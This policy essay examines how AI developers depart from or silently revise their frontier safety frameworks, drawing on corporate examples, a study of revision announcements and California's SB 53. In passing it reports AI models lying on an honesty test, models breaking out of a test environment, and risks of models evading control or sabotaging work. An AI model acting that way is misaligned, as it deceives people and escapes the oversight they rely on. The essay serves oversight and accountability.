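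Outsiders have a limited role. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is rather like checking that a judge named a starting point but not whether the sentence was right. The clause on this review doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, in public or in private, and must approve the reviewers.

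OpenAI relies on a similar internal procedure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, and the company will investigate and take corrective action if the concern is well founded. That clause doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the public. For major releases, however, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. This promise is more like a judge's general duty to give reasons for a sentence than the specific duty to explain a departure.

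The framework, whose text dates from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also has a clause that lets the company lower its own standard openly. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
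- publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

This comes fairly close to the sentencing duty, because it limits the grounds for departing and requires an announcement. But OpenAI only has to acknowledge an adjustment, not explain it, and it decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Those conditions could also allow very weak safeguards. If the rival's model had none, almost any filter would be more protective, and only OpenAI's own view of the overall risk would stop it from removing most of its safeguards.

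Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a rule about when to test again. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their promises. Outsiders can compare Google's conduct with this rule, although it doesn't cover departures.

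### Why departures are hard to identify

Someone has to notice a departure before anyone can ask the developer to explain it, and vague frameworks make departures hard to notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was only 18 per cent, partly because many commitments were missing or vague.

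Vague wording is part of the problem. No company scored as much as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps they would take once a model crossed a threshold, like pausing development, so a company that promised only to consider a pause could keep its promise without pausing.

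Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for involving internal auditors, so they may have nobody whose job is to look for departures. It was also often unclear who had the final say, so an outsider who suspects a departure may not know whose decision to question.

The scores are limited evidence of how companies behave, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written rather than what they did. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. The study also compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A low score suggests that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company departs from its framework, not that it often does.

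A precise promise is much easier to check, even if people disagree about the reason for departing from it. In August 2025 xAI set a limit of 50 per cent on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks this gets the risk backwards, since a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer.

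A promise that sounds firm can also be hard to apply. OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run and stricter security for work on Astra. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter security.

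Whether this was the halt that OpenAI had promised depends on whether the new rules were the safeguards it had to specify, which an outsider can't easily judge. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. When it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 text. Four weeks later it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. But OpenAI could miss its expected update without breaking a promise, because it had only forecast the update.

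A developer may also avoid a departure by concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if a developer did make an unreasonable decision of this kind, a duty to explain departures would not apply, because the developer would have complied on paper.

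### Anthropic's late and incomplete tests

In October 2024, a year after its first policy took effect, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and published a list of four shortfalls. The table gives Anthropic's account of each.

| What the policy required | What Anthropic did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Staff used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities |
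| Particular tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own | Used different tasks without updating the policy | The new tasks were a stronger test, and the policy was ambiguous about whether it needed updating |
| Tests that draw out a model's abilities | Left some basic techniques out of some tests | None for the omission, but it believed the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low |
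| A safety margin to allow for a sixfold scaling-up | Did not design its tests in one area to establish the margin | Its methods could not predict the margin with confidence |

These explanations are better than most that companies gave under the Corporate Governance Code. Anthropic identified each requirement, described what it had done instead, assessed the risk and said what it would change. Outsiders would probably never have heard about a three-day delay if the company had not told them.

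Anthropic gave its weakest explanation for what was probably its most serious shortfall. Its staff had left techniques that it called basic out of the tests, including letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. A model may do much better with these techniques, so a test without them can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic explained why it thought the tests had not missed one, but not why its staff had left the techniques out.

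Readers also can't tell when Anthropic arrived at its reasons. It wrote that the three-day delay had "allowed our teams to refine" their methods. A note written before the deadline would have shown whether staff chose to finish late so that they could run better tests, or were simply running late and found a good use for the time. The first would be a considered departure, while in the second case the reason is closer to an excuse.

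Anthropic addressed three of the four shortfalls partly by rewording its policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, but nobody outside the company could test this from the published account. The account left out which area lacked the safety margin, and the report that recorded the weaknesses in Anthropic's tests was internal.

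### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so it covers OpenAI's own use of the model as well as customers' use.

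OpenAI did not have that protection fully in place. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the event. The company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a formal report on internal safeguards would require.

OpenAI explained why in a note in the same document. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for internal use of every High cybersecurity model. It said it had meant them to apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

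The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, and therefore also a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

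The wording mostly favours the critics. The column that lists the safeguards has no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column that describes the risk. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that could show a model is safe from misalignment. It could therefore have cited GPT-5.3-Codex's limited autonomy in a report on internal safeguards, instead of as a reason why it didn't need one.

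There are some reasons for OpenAI's reading, however. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, it makes sense to require the safeguards only then. Another table in the framework also links long-range autonomy and High capability to a report on misalignment. A court that interpreted the requirement by its purpose might have agreed with OpenAI.

Even on that reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The card doesn't specify how much direction the testers gave the model,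 so this evidence isn't conclusive.

OpenAI also handled similar doubts in different ways. It was not certain that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but assumed so as a precaution. But it concluded that the model did not have long-range autonomy, which it could not measure reliably.

Anthropic had a comparable problem that month with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment. But Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models above a certain level of ability. When developers aren't sure whether a safeguard is compulsory, they can often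 apply it anyway.

Nobody had the job of settling the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before the release, and there were no rulings on OpenAI's clause like the Court of Appeal's on knives taken "to the scene". Only OpenAI's own interpretation had any practical effect. California's Attorney General could have taken the matter up afterwards, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

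### Google's Deep Think update

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer working on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The gain looked like the "material increase in performance" that should lead to new evaluations under Google's framework.

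The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with a report on that model, a week after the Deep Think update. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been using the new model since the update. If so, the public had access to it for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of its predecessor.

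This is plausible, but the test scores don't prove it. The comparison is between a mode that thinks for longer and an ordinary model, so the extra thinking could account for some of the gap. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would better show what the update changed. Also, the account comes from the organisation that made the complaint.

Even if Google's first answer was true, it didn't explain why no new evaluation was necessary. The rule in Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much a model's abilities or performance have improved, and a company can improve performance a great deal without replacing the underlying model. Google would have had to argue that the improvement was not material, or that it didn't affect any of the dangerous abilities in the framework. Better scores on abstract puzzles don't necessarily make a model more useful to someone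 building a weapon, so Google may have had a good argument to make.

Google's second answer may mean it had followed the rule. The words Gallagher quotes require Google to evaluate an updated model, but the Midas Project had asked whether Google had published new evaluations. If the additional tests were thorough and came before the launch, Google may have done what it promised without showing anyone. Only Google could say which model Deep Think was running on, what the additional tests covered and when it ran them.

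### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint about OpenAI concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. It covers four types of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI uses tiers from one to three to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are.

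OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the models' system cards included a risk tier. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of the law. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said companies could choose their own rules but then had to follow them.

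OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess these models, was still the foundation of its approach. Neither statement explains why the risk tiers were missing, and Forlini found the reason unclear.

OpenAI has some room for a defence, because it promises in the newer framework to estimate risks using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no tier descriptions for harmful manipulation and labels most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", so OpenAI might argue that it was not yet practicable to assign some tiers. Its staff may also have assigned a tier internally even if the system card doesn't include one.

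The omission matters less for some risks. OpenAI said Astra had reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which is almost identical to the description of tier three, so anyone who compares the two documents can work out Astra's tier. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons also closely match the older thresholds.

By contrast, the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for whether a model can evade human control in general, though it does track whether a model can speed up AI research, including work on improving itself. Readers would have learned from the new tiers whether OpenAI thought a model could reliably avoid detection, for example. They had good reason to want to know, because some of the company's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

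A reviewer with access to OpenAI's records could probably find out what happened. The company promises in the newer framework to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and it reviews the risk tiers as part of that decision. If its staff followed the procedure, each of the three releases should have a record.

Some outsiders now have more access to OpenAI. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. But an assessor can find that a safeguard works without deciding whether OpenAI kept to its framework.

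### Admitted, disputed or unexplained

A judge who departs from a starting point acknowledges the departure and explains it. Of the developers in these episodes, only Anthropic did something similar. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google instead gave reasons for thinking that they had complied. If developers had to explain only the departures they acknowledged, neither company would have had to explain anything.

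| Episode | How it stands | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Admitted | Records from the time, showing whether staff chose to depart and why |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed, mainly over what a clause means | Authority to interpret the clause, and a better test of autonomy |
| Deep Think | Disputed, over whether new evaluations were necessary and what Google did | The identity of the model, and the results and dates of the additional tests |
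| Missing risk tiers | Unexplained | OpenAI's internal risk assessments, and its reason for leaving out the tiers |

A reviewer would also need different powers to settle each dispute. For GPT-5.3-Codex, most of the relevant text was public, and the main thing missing was someone with the authority to rule on it. For Deep Think, even a reviewer with full authority to interpret Google's framework could not have reached a decision without seeing the company's tests.

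The only episode in which a developer admitted a departure had the least at stake, at least by the developer's own assessment. Anthropic was describing past tests that it considered low-risk, and it had no release to delay. OpenAI and Google were answering questions about models they had just launched. If either had admitted a departure, people would have asked why the model was still available, and OpenAI would have given a regulator evidence against itself.

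These four episodes are probably not representative of all departures. One became known because a company chose to publish it, and the other three because the Midas Project checked public documents and asked questions. Such checks can find a missing tier in a system card, but not a test that staff skipped without recording that they had.

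## Can a developer avoid explaining by rewriting its framework?

A developer can avoid explaining by rewriting its framework if the duty to explain covers only departures. It can delete a promised test from the framework and then skip the test without departing from anything. Developers usually publish some account of a revision, but the most thorough study of these accounts found that they omit or obscure most of the important changes.

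### Why revising is easier than departing

A judge can't amend Schedule 21, but Alder, the imaginary developer, could change "outside experts" to "qualified testers" in its framework just before a release. Changing the wording would be easier than defending a departure, and the new wording would also apply to every later model.

A developer can do something like this without bad faith. In May 2025 Anthropic first applied the protections of ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels", which include security against the theft of a model's weights. The same month, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the security standard by no longer requiring protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states.

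Anthropic published the change, saying that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers it had in mind mostly didn't depend on theft. That may well be right, and its security might have met the old standard anyway. But because Anthropic changed the text, it didn't have to say whether its security would have met that standard.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process is some check on hasty edits, but no regulator or court has to agree to the changes. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unnoticed change as the new baseline.

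### How to count a silent change

Zhu's *Silent Revision* measures how much of a framework revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own account of it. Zhu collected the twelve developers' frameworks and the changelogs and announcements that came with them. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for most of the pairs Zhu left out.

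A commitment is any statement, however weakly worded, that the developer will do something. Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also looked for new commitments. Changing "will" to "may", for example, weakens a commitment. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another.

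For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu allowed three possible answers.

| Change | What the developer's account said | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta would release a high-risk model with safeguards, instead of not releasing it | It had changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
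| Microsoft would discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside testing | Nothing | Silent |

Some descriptions in the middle category are misleading. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it removed the example and referred only to "historical rates", but announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

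Zhu calculates two versions of the silent revision rate:

- **Strict rate** = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- **Lenient rate** = silent changes ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so these rates cover the other eight pairs. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 per cent.

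### What the study found

The strict rate was lowest for Google DeepMind's latest revision (48 per cent) and highest for Microsoft's (86 per cent). Longer accounts were not much more informative. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

When developers changed existing commitments, they mostly loosened them. Of the 306 material changes, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including them lowers the share to just under half. A framework can therefore get longer and add useful promises while most changes to its old ones weaken them.

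Weakenings were also harder to spot than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 per cent and 30 per cent. So developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague if it was a weakening. Zhu makes no claim about motive. The vagueness could be deliberate, or the people who write announcements may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

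A few changes were even harder to find because the developer kept the same version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a slightly different one. Among other edits, it had deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so the framework might no longer apply to a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

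The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and a set of language models coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, Zhu ruled on disputed cases, and every reliability check also used Claude models. Their agreement shows that models can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but they could all misread the changes in the same way. Zhu also wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though its results are not flattering.

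In a sample of fifty changes, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and even tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. On this sample, the strict rate was 58 per cent under Zhu's codes and would have been 52 and 55 per cent under the two models' codes.

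The lenient rate is less reliable. It was 53 per cent until Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate is 49 per cent and the lenient rate 20. It seems safe to conclude that readers can't identify a large share of material changes from developers' accounts, but the exact figures aren't reliable. Zhu had no comparison group, so we don't know whether other industries do any better.

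### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's revision of its policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0 was the largest in the study, with 86 material changes. Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic couldn't provide, even by interim measures, Anthropic would replace it with a weaker model or delete its weights. Anthropic would also pause training on models at least as capable until its security was good enough. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need security strong enough to stop theft by governments.

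An exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group but moved security against governments to the second. It now promises to delay development only when it either has a clear lead over its competitors or needs to catch up after all the competitors at the frontier have put strong safety measures in place.

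Anthropic replaced the old promises with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a sufficiently capable model and has significant redactions.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
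- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements that one company couldn't meet.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible.

Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

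These are serious reasons, and Anthropic stated them openly. But Zhu counted 58 of the 86 changes as silent on the strict reading, and 27 of those as silent even on the lenient one. The table shows how the announcement treated five of the changes.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | What a reader of the announcement would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if security is not good enough | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic was loosening promises of this kind |
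| Delete a model's weights if it can't protect them | No equivalent | The same general point, without mention of weights |
| Full tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | The new timetable, but not that the fourfold trigger had gone |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | No equivalent | Nothing |
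| Plan independent security audits | A looser statement in a separate compliance document | Nothing about the move |

The fourth change affected cyberattacks, the only capability on that list. Anthropic dropped its commitment to assess them under this policy but did not say so in its reasons.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. On a strict reading, this entry departed from the policy then in force, though Anthropic could reply that the link made the announcement part of the changelog. According to its version history, Anthropic published a redline for version 2.2, which amended one footnote, but not for version 3.0.

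An earlier weakening of Anthropic's promise to pause had attracted less attention. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, while keeping a narrower promise to pause. In the changelog, Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, and Zhu found no mention of the softer wording there.

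*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gave Anthropic credit for abandoning its promises openly before it broke them. But Mowshowitz argued that they were still broken promises, and that people had relied on them when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. He quoted an Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who accepted that many staff had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now has to satisfy only itself that its safety arguments are strong, and can change the policy at any time.

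Williams and Freund were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They were rather negative at first but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They noted that the footnote had always made the pause conditional and that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. They also valued the Risk Reports because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main worries were that the new system still relied on Anthropic to report on itself and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

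Williams and Freund also compared the two texts and listed what had changed, which the announcement had not done. One change was the removal of radiological and nuclear risks, for which they found no explanation in the new policy. Outsiders can therefore find a change that a developer doesn't point out, but this takes an expert with time to compare two long documents, and few readers will do that for every revision.

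The rewrite soon mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Under version 2.2, a model that reached the corresponding threshold would have needed security against theft by governments. We can't be sure that Anthropic's finding would have triggered the old requirement, because the old threshold concerned what a particular model could do and Anthropic has since reworded it.

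One of the replacements has also been tried. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used private data from the company. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement is useful to outsiders, and the old pause commitment did not provide it.

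Dropping the commitment has not stopped Anthropic from holding models back either. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive argues for slowing AI development, though he still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). A voluntary pause protects people while it lasts, but unless Anthropic writes this one into its policy, the company can end it without departing from that policy.

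### Reasons and a list of changes

Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a text changed, from an enumeration, which lists what changed. Suppose Alder announces that it has "modernised its testing requirements to reflect two years of experience". This justification may be true, but nobody could tell from it that outside experts no longer have to test high-risk models. An enumeration would read: "Section 4: 'outside experts' is now 'qualified testers'. This is weaker, because our own staff may do the tests."

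An outsider needs both the list of changes and Alder's reason for them. The list shows that the promise is weaker, but not whether Alder had a good reason, such as finding that no outside expert could do the tests safely. Without the list, the outsider can't check whether the reason covers all the changes.

Zhu therefore proposes adding an enumeration duty to the Californian and European rules that already require some explanation of revisions. A developer would have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment, in a form readers could check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this duty automatically.

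The objection is that a redline can bury important changes among trivial ones. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, its redline marked 15 passages. Six were editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine contained five material changes. Anthropic described the revision as "two minor updates" plus some smaller edits for style and clarity. Readers could find two of the five material changes only in the redline, and even the redline didn't make clear whether those two strengthened or weakened the commitment. By Zhu's own definition, then, a redline alone would not fully meet the duty. It would help even less with a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, because it would mark almost every line.

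A developer could publish a redline and a short list of the material changes. Readers could start with the list and use the redline to check that it was complete. The developer might still call a weakening a "clarification", but anyone could check that description against the old and new texts.

Anthropic already does something similar for its Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of each former goal, with the date it was set and what became of it. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the policy since the previous report, under five headings.

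Even a complete list of changes may come too late for anyone to object. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish the new text before any changes took effect. In version 3.0, it promises to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so it can now change a commitment and rely on the new wording the same day. The announcement didn't mention this change either.

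## What do AI laws already require developers to explain?

AI laws mostly require developers to explain why they revise their safety frameworks, but not why they depart from them. California and New York treat a departure as a violation the state can fine, and don't require the developer to give reasons. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to record their reasons for departures, but they don't have to publish the record or send it to a regulator unprompted. Illinois goes furthest. From 2028, outside auditors there must report material departures and the reasons for them, and developers must publish the reports.

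### California's duty to comply

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

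AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mainly requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's own use of its models. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a sentence that promises very little, such as "we use outside testers where appropriate", would probably cover outside testing.

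The words "comply with" in SB 53 make whatever the developer promises legally binding. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, promises that outside experts will test every High-risk model, then releases one without that testing. Alder has broken the law even if no qualified expert was available, whereas a judge who departs from a starting point for a good reason has done nothing wrong. Alder's reason might persuade the state's Attorney General not to sue, or might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. But the law doesn't require Alder to give its reason, or to tell anyone that it skipped the test.

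By contrast, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material" or set any standard for the justification. It also doesn't require a list of what changed, which Zhu proposes adding. Alder could probably meet the justification requirement with a sentence about modernising its testing requirements.

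SB 53 also doesn't specify which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a developer has to publish a change. Alder could change "outside experts" to "qualified testers" on 1 March, release its model on 2 March, and publish the new wording with its justification on 31 March. Alder broke its framework on 2 March if the published version still applied, but if the new one did, it was following a rule that nobody outside the company could have known about.

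Under SB 53, a developer that openly departs from its safety framework risks a fine, however good its explanation. A developer that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a legal reason to change the commitment first.

Lawmakers deliberately left the content of frameworks to developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a similar logic. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

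This is a reasonable way to regulate models that don't exist yet, but it would be better if the frameworks were precise. The Carnegie report lists how detailed they should be among the questions California must settle at the start of implementation. A duty to comply with the frameworks will achieve little until the state settles that question.

### What developers may say and leave out

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

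The exception could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same clause differently. If a court decided that OpenAI had misread its framework honestly and reasonably, OpenAI's statement that it was confident it had complied would be lawful. But the exception covers only statements, so the missing safeguards would still be a violation, and OpenAI could owe a penalty for them.

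Without some exception of this kind, cautious lawyers would stop developers from discussing their compliance. But combining the exception with penalties for departures doesn't encourage candour. A developer that admits a departure gives the Attorney General evidence of a violation, while one that denies it on reasonable grounds adds nothing to its liability. Anthropic published its list of four shortfalls in 2024, before the law existed. A company that published a similar list about its legally required framework today could be admitting to as many as four violations, with penalties totalling up to $4 million.

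Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of their frameworks. The report is due by the day of release, much sooner than the justification for revising a framework.

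But the developer reports only the steps it took. The report would have no heading for the test Alder skipped, although Alder would risk making a misleading statement if it implied that outsiders had done the test. A reader who compared the report with Alder's framework might notice that the test was missing. The Midas Project used roughly this method when it alleged that OpenAI had left out its risk tiers, but it works only if the framework is specific enough to reveal a gap.

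SB 53 comes closest to a comply-or-explain duty in its rules on redactions. Developers must publish the required documents in full, except where they need to redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Alder would therefore have to give a reason for blacking out a paragraph about its outside testing, but not for cancelling the testing.

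The redaction rule shows that legislators were able to require AI developers to explain departures. It limits the grounds for departing, requires reasons in the published document, and preserves the evidence needed to check those reasons.

### How California would find out

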